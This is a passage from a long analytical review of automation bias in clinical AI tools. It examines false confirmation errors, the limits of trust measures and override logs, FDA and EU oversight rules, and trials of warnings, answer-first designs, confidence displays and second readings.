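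The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58 per cent of the time) than on beneficial advice (22 per cent). That comparison may be misleading, because much of the gap could come from how rarely clinicians revised their notes. The researchers audited the 37 most serious harmful replies and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. An error of this kind reaches the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas beneficial advice counts only if she changes something. The advice led to no changes in 62 per cent of visits.

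A clinician makes a false confirmation error, in the strict sense, when she keeps a wrong treatment that the AI endorsed. Agweyu and colleagues did not count these errors separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In 420 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan from their first notes. In 362 of these, the AI had given helpful advice that they didn't take. False confirmations are most likely to be among the other 58 visits, about 4 per cent of the total, although in some of these the AI may have made an irrelevant comment instead of agreeing. Clinicians therefore kept a risky plan despite helpful advice about six times as often as they kept one that the AI had not corrected.

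All these counts depend on physicians' opinions of written notes. One reviewer rated 10 of the 37 replies judged most harmful. A clinician may also have pressed the button before typing a diagnosis she already had in mind, so the AI did not necessarily cause later changes to the notes.

The sample also leaves out visits in which clinicians didn't use the tool. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that they used it in 47 per cent of visits, and that some skipped it when they felt confident about the case. A clinician who was confident but wrong might therefore have missed advice that could have corrected her.

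### A randomised trial of the next version

The next version of the tool checked clinicians' notes automatically and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the same clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

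Physicians also reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 cases where the signal was red. They rated 92 per cent of it as safe and appropriate and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice to follow it or not was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, in most of these cases the clinician had probably relied on it too little.

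A green signal next to a wrong diagnosis would have been a false confirmation. The review of the advice covered only red signals, so it can't show how often this happened. Comparing treatment failures doesn't show it either, because a failure counts the same whether the tool confirmed the clinician's error or the clinician made it without the tool.

| Study | Clinician's view before advice | Correct answer | What the AI showed |
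|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues: simulated ward | Recorded as a dose | Doses classed as safe or unsafe, with no single right dose | Recorded, with the same explanations for safe and unsafe advice |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatologists | Not recorded | Known from biopsies | Recorded |
| Agweyu and colleagues: clinic visits | Recorded in the notes | Physicians' judgement | Recorded in full |
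| Agweyu and colleagues: randomised trial | Recorded in the notes, though the AI may already have commented on earlier entries | Physicians' judgement, for a sample of visits | Recorded as text and a colour |

### Why agreement leaves no trace in override logs

An override log records when a clinician dismisses an AI's alert or recommendation. If the AI outputs "pneumonia" and the doctor has already written "pneumonia", she has nothing to dismiss, so the log has no entry whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure.

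A log can even look better as shared errors become more common. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the doctor and the AI disagree about 38 patients if they share 6 errors, but only 26 if they share 12. The doctor then has fewer recommendations to override. A hospital might take this as a sign that the tool is working well, even though twice as many patients have a wrong diagnosis that nobody has questioned.

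A log of accepted advice doesn't show whether the AI changed the doctor's answer unless it also records the doctor's earlier answer. Incident reports depend on someone noticing that a patient was harmed and suspecting the tool. If the doctor and the AI both missed a patient's heart failure, a colleague who later finds it may see only an ordinary misdiagnosis.

Two PubMed searches, one for language-model tools in clinical use and one for radiology AI in practice since 2025, found no study that counted false confirmation errors in real patients. The searches did not cover hospitals' override logs, incident registries or news reports, which may contain such counts.

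The researchers running the Kenyan trial plan to release clinicians' notes, the AI's replies and the colour signals by mid-2027, along with physicians' ratings of 2,000 visits. Anyone may then be able to count the visits in which the signal was green and the physicians judged the diagnosis wrong.

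## Why a rise in trust does not show that a tool is safe

Trust is much easier to measure than shared errors, because a hospital needs only a questionnaire. But more trust is an improvement only if doctors trusted the tool too little before, and the questionnaire can't show whether they did.

### How researchers measure trust

The simplest measure of trust is a single rating. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their trust on a slider from 1 to 10 after each chatbot answer. Rating every answer lets researchers compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones. But one person may give a 7 because the answer seems right, and another because they think the system is usually right.

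Longer questionnaires can measure such things separately. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cognition-based trust, which rests on judging a system to be clear and competent, from affect-based trust, which comes from feelings and past experience. Some researchers use a stand-in for trust, such as a doctor's intention to use a tool or confidence in her own diagnosis.

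Interviews can show what clinicians' trust depends on. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark while they tried out a model that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs. The psychologists considered screening before an interview low-risk, and were willing to rely on the model for it if there were safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They liked seeing how uncertain each prediction was and which factors counted for and against it, and they wanted continuing evidence of how well the model performed. A single trust rating, such as 7 out of 10, would not record these conditions. But the patient records were artificial, and the interviews could not show whether the psychologists would have rejected a wrong prediction.

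Ding and colleagues also looked at behaviour, using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves him to repair the car unsupervised. If Baier is right, a doctor who trusts an AI more will check it less. Rules for medical AI rely on doctors to check its advice, so a rise in trust could be a warning sign.

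### Ten studies of clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched two databases in March 2023 for studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Ten of the 778 records they screened qualified. Six used only questionnaires, two used only interviews, and two used both. Five studies reported that explanations increased trust. Two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation, two found no effect, and one reached no conclusion.

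The five positive results are weaker evidence than they first appear. One came from a study of ten physicians, and another did not clearly report its number of participants or how it measured trust. In a third, 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that highlighted regions on an image had increased their trust. They had to judge what had changed their own minds, which is less reliable than comparing ratings given with and without the highlighting. The largest study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them. But physicians who already like AI may also be more inclined to call it explainable. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

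None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was warranted. Rosenbacke and colleagues point this out and warn that explanations may create too much trust as well as too little.

In two of the studies, Naiseh and colleagues examined how clinicians used the explanations. In interviews about cancer prescribing, physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped the explanations, misunderstood them, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones. The review gives no rates for either finding, so the size of the effect is unclear.

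Trust ratings can also miss a benefit. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, marks on chest X-rays that explained correct advice made non-radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, though the improvement was barely statistically significant. The marks had little or no effect on trust, so a hospital that judged them by trust alone would have decided they were useless.

### What the melanoma ratings measured

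For each image in the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues report that adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis increased trust by 17.5 per cent and confidence by 12.3 per cent, but did not clearly improve accuracy.

The ratings rose less than those percentages suggest. Average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 points, or by 3 to 4 per cent. Average trust rose from about 6.7 points to between 6.95 and 7.2, or by 3 to 7 per cent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The researchers seem to have calculated the percentage change for each image and averaged those changes, which exaggerates increases. If one rating goes from 4 to 8 and another from 8 to 4, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is a gain of 25 per cent. Both increases were small but statistically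 significant, so they were probably real.

Agreement with the AI was linked to a much larger difference in trust than explanations were. Clinicians gave an average trust rating of 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it didn't, a gap more than five times as large as the rise that came with explanations. It is reasonable for clinicians to distrust a diagnosis they believe is wrong, but this also means that a tool can get high ratings for confirming their mistakes. The doctor who treated the woman with heart failure agreed with "pneumonia", so she would probably have rated the tool highly for that patient.

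When clinicians agreed with the AI, they trusted it slightly more if its explanation overlapped with the reasons they had given in the first round. The correlation was only 0.09, but it did not appear in the round without explanations. This is weak evidence that clinicians find an explanation reassuring when it repeats what they have already noticed.

In the round with explanations, the tool also showed how certain each prediction was. Clinicians' average trust was almost identical for predictions with high certainty (6.95) and low certainty (6.96). If the low-certainty predictions were less likely to be correct, clinicians should have trusted them less.

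### Confidence while accuracy fell

A doctor's confidence in her own diagnosis could protect patients if it fell whenever advice misled her, because she would then be more likely to order another test. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 50 general practitioners (GPs), reported in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021). Each GP looked at ten skin lesions with short patient histories, made a diagnosis, chose a management plan and rated their confidence. They then saw the output of a fictitious AI and could change all three answers.

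The AI was right about eight lesions. It was wrong about the other two, calling a harmless lesion malignant and a malignant one harmless.

| Lesions | Right diagnoses before AI | Right diagnoses after AI | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five common lesions, AI right | 73.6% | 86.8% | +12.7 points |
| Three uncertain lesions, AI right | 37.5% | 54% | +1.5 points |
| Two lesions, AI wrong | 46% | 22% | +5.7 points |

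Only the first change in confidence was statistically significant. The rise of 5.7 points could be due to chance, and Micocci and colleagues conclude that wrong advice did not affect confidence. The pilot provides stronger evidence that the number of correct diagnoses fell by more than half, with no sign that the GPs became less confident. The share of correct management plans also fell, from 54 to 25 per cent.

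The GPs also answered questions about their general attitude to new medical devices. Their answers did not clearly separate those who resisted the wrong diagnoses from those who gave in, but the two groups did differ clearly in whether they regularly used a dermatoscope, the magnifier for examining moles. Only about five GPs met the researchers' standard for resisting, so a questionnaire might separate the two more clearly in a larger group.

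The pilot did not compare advice with and without an explanation, so it shows only how the GPs' confidence changed when the advice was wrong. All the results for wrong advice come from two lesions, which may have been unusually misleading. The GPs knew that no real AI was involved, and three-quarters of them had less than five years' experience.

### Citations chosen at random

In their paper on CORA, the system that answers dermatology questions with citations, Chanda and colleagues cite the experiment by Ding and colleagues as evidence that even randomly selected citations increase trust. If so, people trust an answer more because it has a citation, regardless of what the citation refers to.

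Ding and colleagues recruited 303 lay people online and let each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. The relevant citations were web pages that a search engine found after ChatGPT had written its answer, so they were not the answer's sources. The random citations were web pages found for other participants' questions. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number.

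Answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73 out of 10. Relevant citations raised ratings by 0.39 points after adjustment for participants' backgrounds. Answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, or about 0.13 points higher than those with none. Treating every rating as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of −0.1 to 0.3 for that last difference. These figures don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Participants who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than other participants trusted an answer with no citation.

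Participants checked citations for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but it isn't clear whether checking lowered their trust or they were already doubtful when they checked. Participants who checked a random citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers significantly lower, so finding one irrelevant source doesn't seem to have damaged their trust in the system.

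The experiment is reasonable evidence that relevant-looking citations slightly raise lay people's trust. It did not measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them. Doctors may also respond differently to medical sources.

### The same net gain with more harm

Trust could rise while a tool becomes more dangerous, as in this invented example. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients and would diagnose 700 correctly on their own, while the AI would diagnose 800 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the AI is right about 240 patients and only the doctors are right about 140. The hospital can show the AI's advice with or without an explanation.

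| | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' errors corrected (out of a possible 240) | 80 | 100 |
| New errors caused (out of a possible 140) | 20 | 40 |
| Net gain in right diagnoses | 60 | 60 |
| Relative AI reliance | 33% | 42% |
| Relative self-reliance | 86% | 71% |
| Benefit if an error caused does twice the harm that a correction prevents | 40 | 20 |

Doctors make 760 correct diagnoses with or without explanations, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference. But with explanations, they switch from their own answer to the AI's 140 times instead of 100. Clinicians in the melanoma study trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, so doctors would probably rate the version with explanations higher on a trust questionnaire.

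The last row of the table comes from a simple sum:

benefit = errors corrected − (harm of an error caused ÷ harm prevented by a correction) × errors caused

If an error caused by the advice does twice as much harm as a correction prevents, plain advice has a net benefit of 80 − 2 × 20 = 40, and explained advice has a net benefit of 100 − 2 × 40 = 20. The net benefit of explained advice falls to zero at a ratio of 2.5, and that of plain advice falls to zero at a ratio of 4. If a caused error does only half as much harm as a correction prevents, explained advice is better, by 80 to 70.

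Missed heart failure harms a patient equally whether the AI misled the doctor or the doctor would have missed it anyway. The ratio differs from 1 when the tool corrects one kind of mistake and causes another. For example, a skin cancer tool might mostly prevent unnecessary mole removals, while its errors mostly lead doctors to leave melanomas in place. The ratio would then be much higher than 2. It would be well below 1 for a tool that finds missed melanomas but causes some unnecessary removals.

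The example also leaves out the 60 patients whom both the doctor and the AI get wrong. If explanations make doctors less likely to reconsider those shared errors, the version with explanations is worse than it appears in the table.

### The cost of distrust

Clinicians can't benefit from a tool they don't trust enough to use. In the example, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would avoid the 20 or 40 new errors but leave 240 patients with wrong diagnoses that the AI could have corrected. When the AI was right, the GPs in the pilot gained 13 percentage points on common lesions and 16.5 on uncertain ones. Physicians using CORA lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

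When clinicians ignore an accurate tool, an explanation that increases their trust may help patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest using explanations this way when an AI is more accurate than physicians. Kelly and colleagues describe trust as necessary for adoption, but they agree with an earlier review that it should be appropriate "rather than maximized".

A hospital can't judge from an average trust rating whether clinicians' trust is appropriate. Suppose clinicians rate their trust in a tool's advice at 5 out of 10, and one type of explanation raises this to 7 whether the advice is right or wrong. Another type raises it to 7 when the advice is right and lowers it to 4 when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the average trust rating is 7.0 with the first type and 6.4 with the second, although only the second would help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Researchers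 who collect trust ratings should therefore report them separately for right and wrong advice.

Measuring trust is useful mainly for predicting whether clinicians will use a tool and for finding out why they don't. A hospital that wants to know whether the tool is safe should measure appropriate reliance, which it can do only from clinicians' decisions.

### What a study should report

Chanda and colleagues argue in the CORA paper that accuracy alone is also an inadequate measure, because average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch. They cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95 per cent of which used accuracy as their main measure.

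Their study reports both measures of reliance, and its chart places the result in a quadrant labelled "appropriate reliance". That label is too favorable, because when CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician gave it up about a third of the time.

These measures cover only four of the eight outcomes. A fuller report would include the following, separately for advice with and without an explanation.

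| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Counts of all eight outcomes | They include errors that clinician and AI share, which the reliance measures omit |
| For questions with several options, whether a wrong clinician and a wrong AI chose the same answer | Only then has the AI confirmed the clinician's mistake |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | They separate missed corrections from abandoned right answers |
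| Confidence in final answers that are wrong | A clinician who is wrong but unsure may still order another test |
| Likely harm from each error, by severity | A net gain in right answers can hide a net loss for patients |

Researchers could measure severity by asking clinicians to grade the likely consequences of each answer without knowing which group it came from. The clinicians should grade the treatment as well as the diagnosis. For the two lesions that the AI got wrong in the GP pilot, 46 per cent of the GPs' initial diagnoses were right but 54 per cent of their initial plans were, so some GPs chose the right plan for a lesion they had misdiagnosed.

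### How many decisions a study needs

Relative self-reliance is difficult to estimate because it uses only the cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Suppose the true figure is near 50 per cent and researchers want a 95 per cent interval that extends no more than 10 percentage points either way. The usual formula is:

decisions needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected proportion (0.5) and d is the margin (0.1), so the study needs about 96 eligible decisions. If 5 per cent of all decisions are eligible, it needs about 1,920 decisions in total, and if only 1 per cent are eligible, it needs about 9,600. More accurate systems are harder to test because they make fewer mistakes.

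The CORA study estimated relative self-reliance at 64.6 per cent, but the interval is wide, from 51.0 to 78.4, because only 48 of its 736 decisions were eligible. Physicians may have given up anything from a fifth to half of their right answers. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would have required about 1,350 decisions in total.

Comparing two versions of a tool requires even more decisions. To estimate the difference in relative self-reliance between plain and explained advice to within 10 points, researchers need about 192 eligible decisions for each version. If 5 per cent of decisions are eligible, that means collecting about 3,840 decisions for each version.

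All these figures assume that decisions are independent, but some doctors are more easily swayed than others, so two decisions by the same doctor tell researchers less than one decision each by two doctors. The usual correction multiplies the number of decisions by:

1 + (eligible decisions per doctor − 1) × correlation between one doctor's decisions

If each doctor judges 48 cases and 5 per cent are eligible, she contributes 2.4 eligible decisions on average. With a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.28, and the study needs about 2,460 decisions from 51 doctors instead of 1,920 from 40. If each doctor judges 192 cases, the multiplier rises to 2.72 and the study needs about 5,200 decisions. Recruiting more doctors is therefore better than giving each doctor more cases.

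Cases can cluster in the same way. The GP pilot collected 100 decisions on wrong advice, but they were all about the same two lesions. Adding a thousand GPs would have given a very precise estimate for those lesions but little information about others.

Researchers can reduce the total by including more cases that the AI gets wrong, then weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. This works only if doctors respond to each case as they normally would. Doctors who notice that the AI is wrong unusually often may become more suspicious of it than they would be in a clinic.

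### What current rules assume

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets these criteria.

The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the software, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant information about the patient and flag anything unknown, such as missing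 or unexpected data. The agency warns against information overload and advises developers to put the most important information first.

The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers the problem worse in urgent situations. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a reason to fail a different criterion, so the new version ties it more closely to independent review.

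The criterion assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will use their own judgement. But in the experiments with practising clinicians, explanations did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice. Those experiments don't directly test the guidance, because most of them showed reasons for a single output, while the FDA also asks for evidence about the whole system. Knowing that a tool often misses heart failure might be more useful to a doctor than a list of findings that suggest pneumonia. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to do usability testing, but for this criterion it doesn't recommend measuring how often clinicians reject wrong advice.

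Many of the tools in those experiments could not qualify for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images, such as chest X-rays or photographs of moles, is a regulated device no matter how well its output is explained. The tool in the opening example would be a device if it analysed the woman's X-ray directly. If it instead used the radiologist's written report to list possible diagnoses, it might be exempt, provided the decision was not time-critical. Even with that version, the doctor could have reviewed the basis for the advice and still made the same mistake.

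Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, also refers to automation bias. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limitations and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when a system makes recommendations for a human decision. These duties do not apply yet.

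Article 14 sets no minimum for how often the people overseeing a system must catch its errors. Awareness of automation bias may help a doctor who notices that she is about to replace her own diagnosis with the AI's. It helps her less when the AI confirms a wrong diagnosis she has already made, because she reached it herself and may not feel that she is relying on the AI.

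## Trials of ways to make wrong advice easier to reject

Anything that makes clinicians warier of an AI will help them reject its wrong advice, but it may also lead them to reject right advice. Suppose a measure makes doctors 10 percentage points less likely to switch whenever the AI contradicts them. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the doctor alone is right about 14 and the AI alone is right about 24. The measure would preserve 1.4 right diagnoses but prevent 2.4 corrections, so one more patient in 100 would be misdiagnosed. A useful measure has to make doctors more selective, and a trial can show this only if it reports how doctors respond to both right and wrong advice.

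### Answering before seeing the advice

Much of the work on this problem goes back to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*. It tested "cognitive forcing", or designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The 199 participants, recruited online, chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation from the start. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others.

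Fogliato and colleagues tested the first of these designs on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful, but they took no longer. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a problem for Kempt and Nagel's rule, which relies on disagreement to bring in a second doctor, and it suggests that a hospital using the rule would have to make the second opinion compulsory.

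The dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues include the largest test involving physicians of whether it matters when people see the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned both the lay people and the primary care physicians to one of two orders. In the human-first order, participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's advice. In the AI-first order, they diagnosed it with the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

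Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, the share who were fully deferential (right only when the AI was right) was 19.0 percentage points higher in the AI-first order. This was the largest increase for any type of explanation, but it was not statistically significant. Adjusting for differences between the physicians reduced it to 12.1 points (95% interval −4.4 to 28.6). The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is three or four people. Among physicians who saw only the AI's prediction, deference was almost the same in both orders. Among lay people, deference was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first order, which was also not significant.

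Accounts of the published study make stronger claims. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and the preprint calls the result clear evidence for having the human make a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion. But the preprint's supplement reports no significant difference for physicians with any type of explanation.

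Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Lay people scored 0.5 points higher when they went first (−1.7 to +2.6), and physicians scored 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to +5.0). More deference does not necessarily lower average accuracy when the AI is usually right. The physicians' interval is so wide that going first could have substantially helped or harmed their accuracy. The experiment also can't show how much time answering first takes, because everyone made two decisions per image to equalise the effort.

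The AI-first groups also provide a small test of asking people to reconsider after seeing the advice. Hiding the advice and asking for a second decision changed accuracy by 0.2 points in lay people and 2.3 points in physicians, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Participants had probably already anchored on the AI's answer.

Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's is meant to make wrong advice easier to reject. A doctor who has written "heart failure" before the AI outputs "pneumonia" has her own diagnosis to defend. But if she also wrote "pneumonia" and both are wrong, the AI's answer falsely confirms hers. It looks like an independent second opinion, and she has already committed herself. Agreement is some evidence that a diagnosis is right, but it is weakest in hard cases, where she most needs help. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, and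 none who started out wrong reached the right answer when the AI was also wrong.

### Warnings about error

Reading a one-sentence warning takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether such a warning works. None of the participants were clinicians. The first experiment used 175 university students with an average age of 18.5, and the other two used 198 and 243 people recruited online.

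Participants imagined that they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was always wrong about one type, such as those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

| Message before the task | Errors on the type the AI got wrong | Errors on that type after the AI was off |
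|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |

The general warning in the second experiment clearly reduced errors. In the first experiment, students told that 20 per cent of recommendations were wrong did better than students given no message, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when those given no message had come to follow the AI more. The paper's abstract concludes that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Students given the error message did do better on average than those given the accuracy message, but the difference was not statistically significant.

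Knowing how often the AI fails did not seem to explain the improvement. The students who received no figure followed the AI's mistakes most often, yet at the end they estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the true 17 per cent than either of the other groups. Participants who followed more of the AI's mistakes also rated it as more helpful.

The warnings did not make participants noticeably worse on pictures the AI classified correctly. This is weak evidence that warnings do no harm, because participants hardly needed the AI. Without it, they made almost no mistakes on most of the pictures, and in the third experiment people who worked with the AI, even after a warning, made more errors than people who worked alone. Participants would have lost nothing by ignoring the AI completely, but a primary care doctor looking at an unfamiliar rash would lose a great deal. Participants also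 read the warning minutes before the task, whereas a doctor might see the same sentence every day for a year.

### Training in how language models fail

Training could do more than a warning by teaching doctors what kinds of mistakes to expect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The recommendations were unaltered for half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

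Physicians given error-free advice on all six cases scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Those given flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These differences are averages over all six cases, so if scores on the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the differences on the other three were about twice as large.

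The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial, has the same limitation because all 60 participants had received training.

The errors also did less harm than the full 14 points, because no group worked without ChatGPT and the comparison is between good advice and bad advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every error would probably still have scored lower, having missed the help that the other group received on those three cases. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course immediately or later, then test both groups on the same mixture of right and wrong advice before the second group took it.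 The course also takes twenty hours, far more of a clinician's time than any of the other measures require.

### Showing how sure the system is

A system can attach a probability or a colour to each piece of advice so that clinicians know when to check it. This helps only if the system shows lower confidence when its advice is wrong, and if clinicians respond to the difference. In the melanoma study, clinicians did not seem to respond, since they trusted predictions with high and low certainty equally. The medical students in Wuhan did better after wrong advice when they saw probabilities for two drugs than when they saw a single recommendation.

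*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of such a display in 72 physicians with AI training. They evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a traffic light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families.

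The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence here that a measure can help practising doctors, because both groups received the same flawed advice and only one received the measure. The score combines several aspects of reasoning, so we can't tell from the difference alone how much came from rejecting errors and how much from making better use of sound advice. We also can't separate the effect of the statement about general accuracy from that of the traffic light.

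I expect the gain to be smaller in practice. The researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so other models had a good chance of noticing them. When a model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, other models may well make it too, since different models often give the same answers. Errors also appeared in half of the cases, which gave physicians more reason to heed the lights than if red lights were rare. A doctor can read a traffic light in a moment, but the hospital has to run several extra models for every case.

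### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Most explanations give reasons for one answer. A system could instead show which findings fit each possible diagnosis and which don't. In the opening example, it would show that crackles and breathlessness fit heart failure as well as pneumonia. The doctor might then notice that nothing on the list rules out heart failure.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a non-medical system that showed evidence for and against whichever answer the user was considering, without recommending one. Its users made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but they also missed slightly more of the AI's correct answers.

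Experiments with clinicians suggest that how advice is presented matters. The lung cancer tool showed findings for and against a prediction it had already made, and doctors still followed most of its wrong predictions. A ranked list includes alternatives, but its top entry still serves as a recommendation. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists usually followed the top entry even when it was wrong. Neither experiment compared its format with the same evidence shown without a recommendation.

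Zewe's MIT News article suggests combining this idea with an initial answer from the clinician, who would give a hypothesis before the AI pointed out other conditions to consider. The AI would never simply agree, which removes the usual source of false confirmation. A doctor who was right would have more to read, and might order unnecessary tests.

### When clinician and AI already agree

Many proposals have no effect on shared errors because they apply only when the clinician and the AI disagree. Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians a short rationale in routine cases, and conflicting features or similar past cases when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. They also suggest calling in a second doctor when the AI's advice has substantially changed the first doctor's assessment. Neither step would have helped the woman with heart failure, because her doctor and the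 AI agreed from the start.

| Measure | Effect when clinician and AI share a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Answering first | The AI's agreement looks like independent support |
| Warning or training | Applies to every case but gives no reason to doubt this one |
| Traffic light | Red may prompt another look, but green adds to the reassurance |
| Evidence for and against, shown every time | May reveal a finding that doesn't fit |
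| Extra evidence or a second doctor after disagreement | None |
| Blind second reading of a sample | May find the error if the case is in the sample |

In a blind second reading, another doctor diagnoses the patient without seeing the first doctor's answer or the AI's, so she doesn't start from two opinions that agree. Jongsma and Sand objected that a second doctor in every case would use up the time AI is meant to save, but a hospital could re-read only a small share of the cases where the first doctor and the AI agree. Similarly, American laboratories must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cervical smears that their technicians read as negative, including some chosen at random.

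None of the trials described here included a blind second reading of agreed cases, but the 400 invented patients from the theory section give an idea of what to expect. Doctor and AI agreed about 296 of them and were wrong about 48, almost all of them hard cases, which doctors get right only one time in ten. If a second doctor of the same ability read all 296, she would give the right answer for about 7 of the 48 errors. She would also give a wrong answer for about 29 patients whose diagnosis was right, so only about one in five of her disagreements would point to a real mistake.

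A specialist who was right about half of the hard cases and 95 per cent of the easy ones would do better, finding about 25 of the 48 errors and wrongly disputing about 15 correct diagnoses. If she reviewed only a 10 per cent sample, she would find just two or three errors, and patients outside the sample would be no safer.

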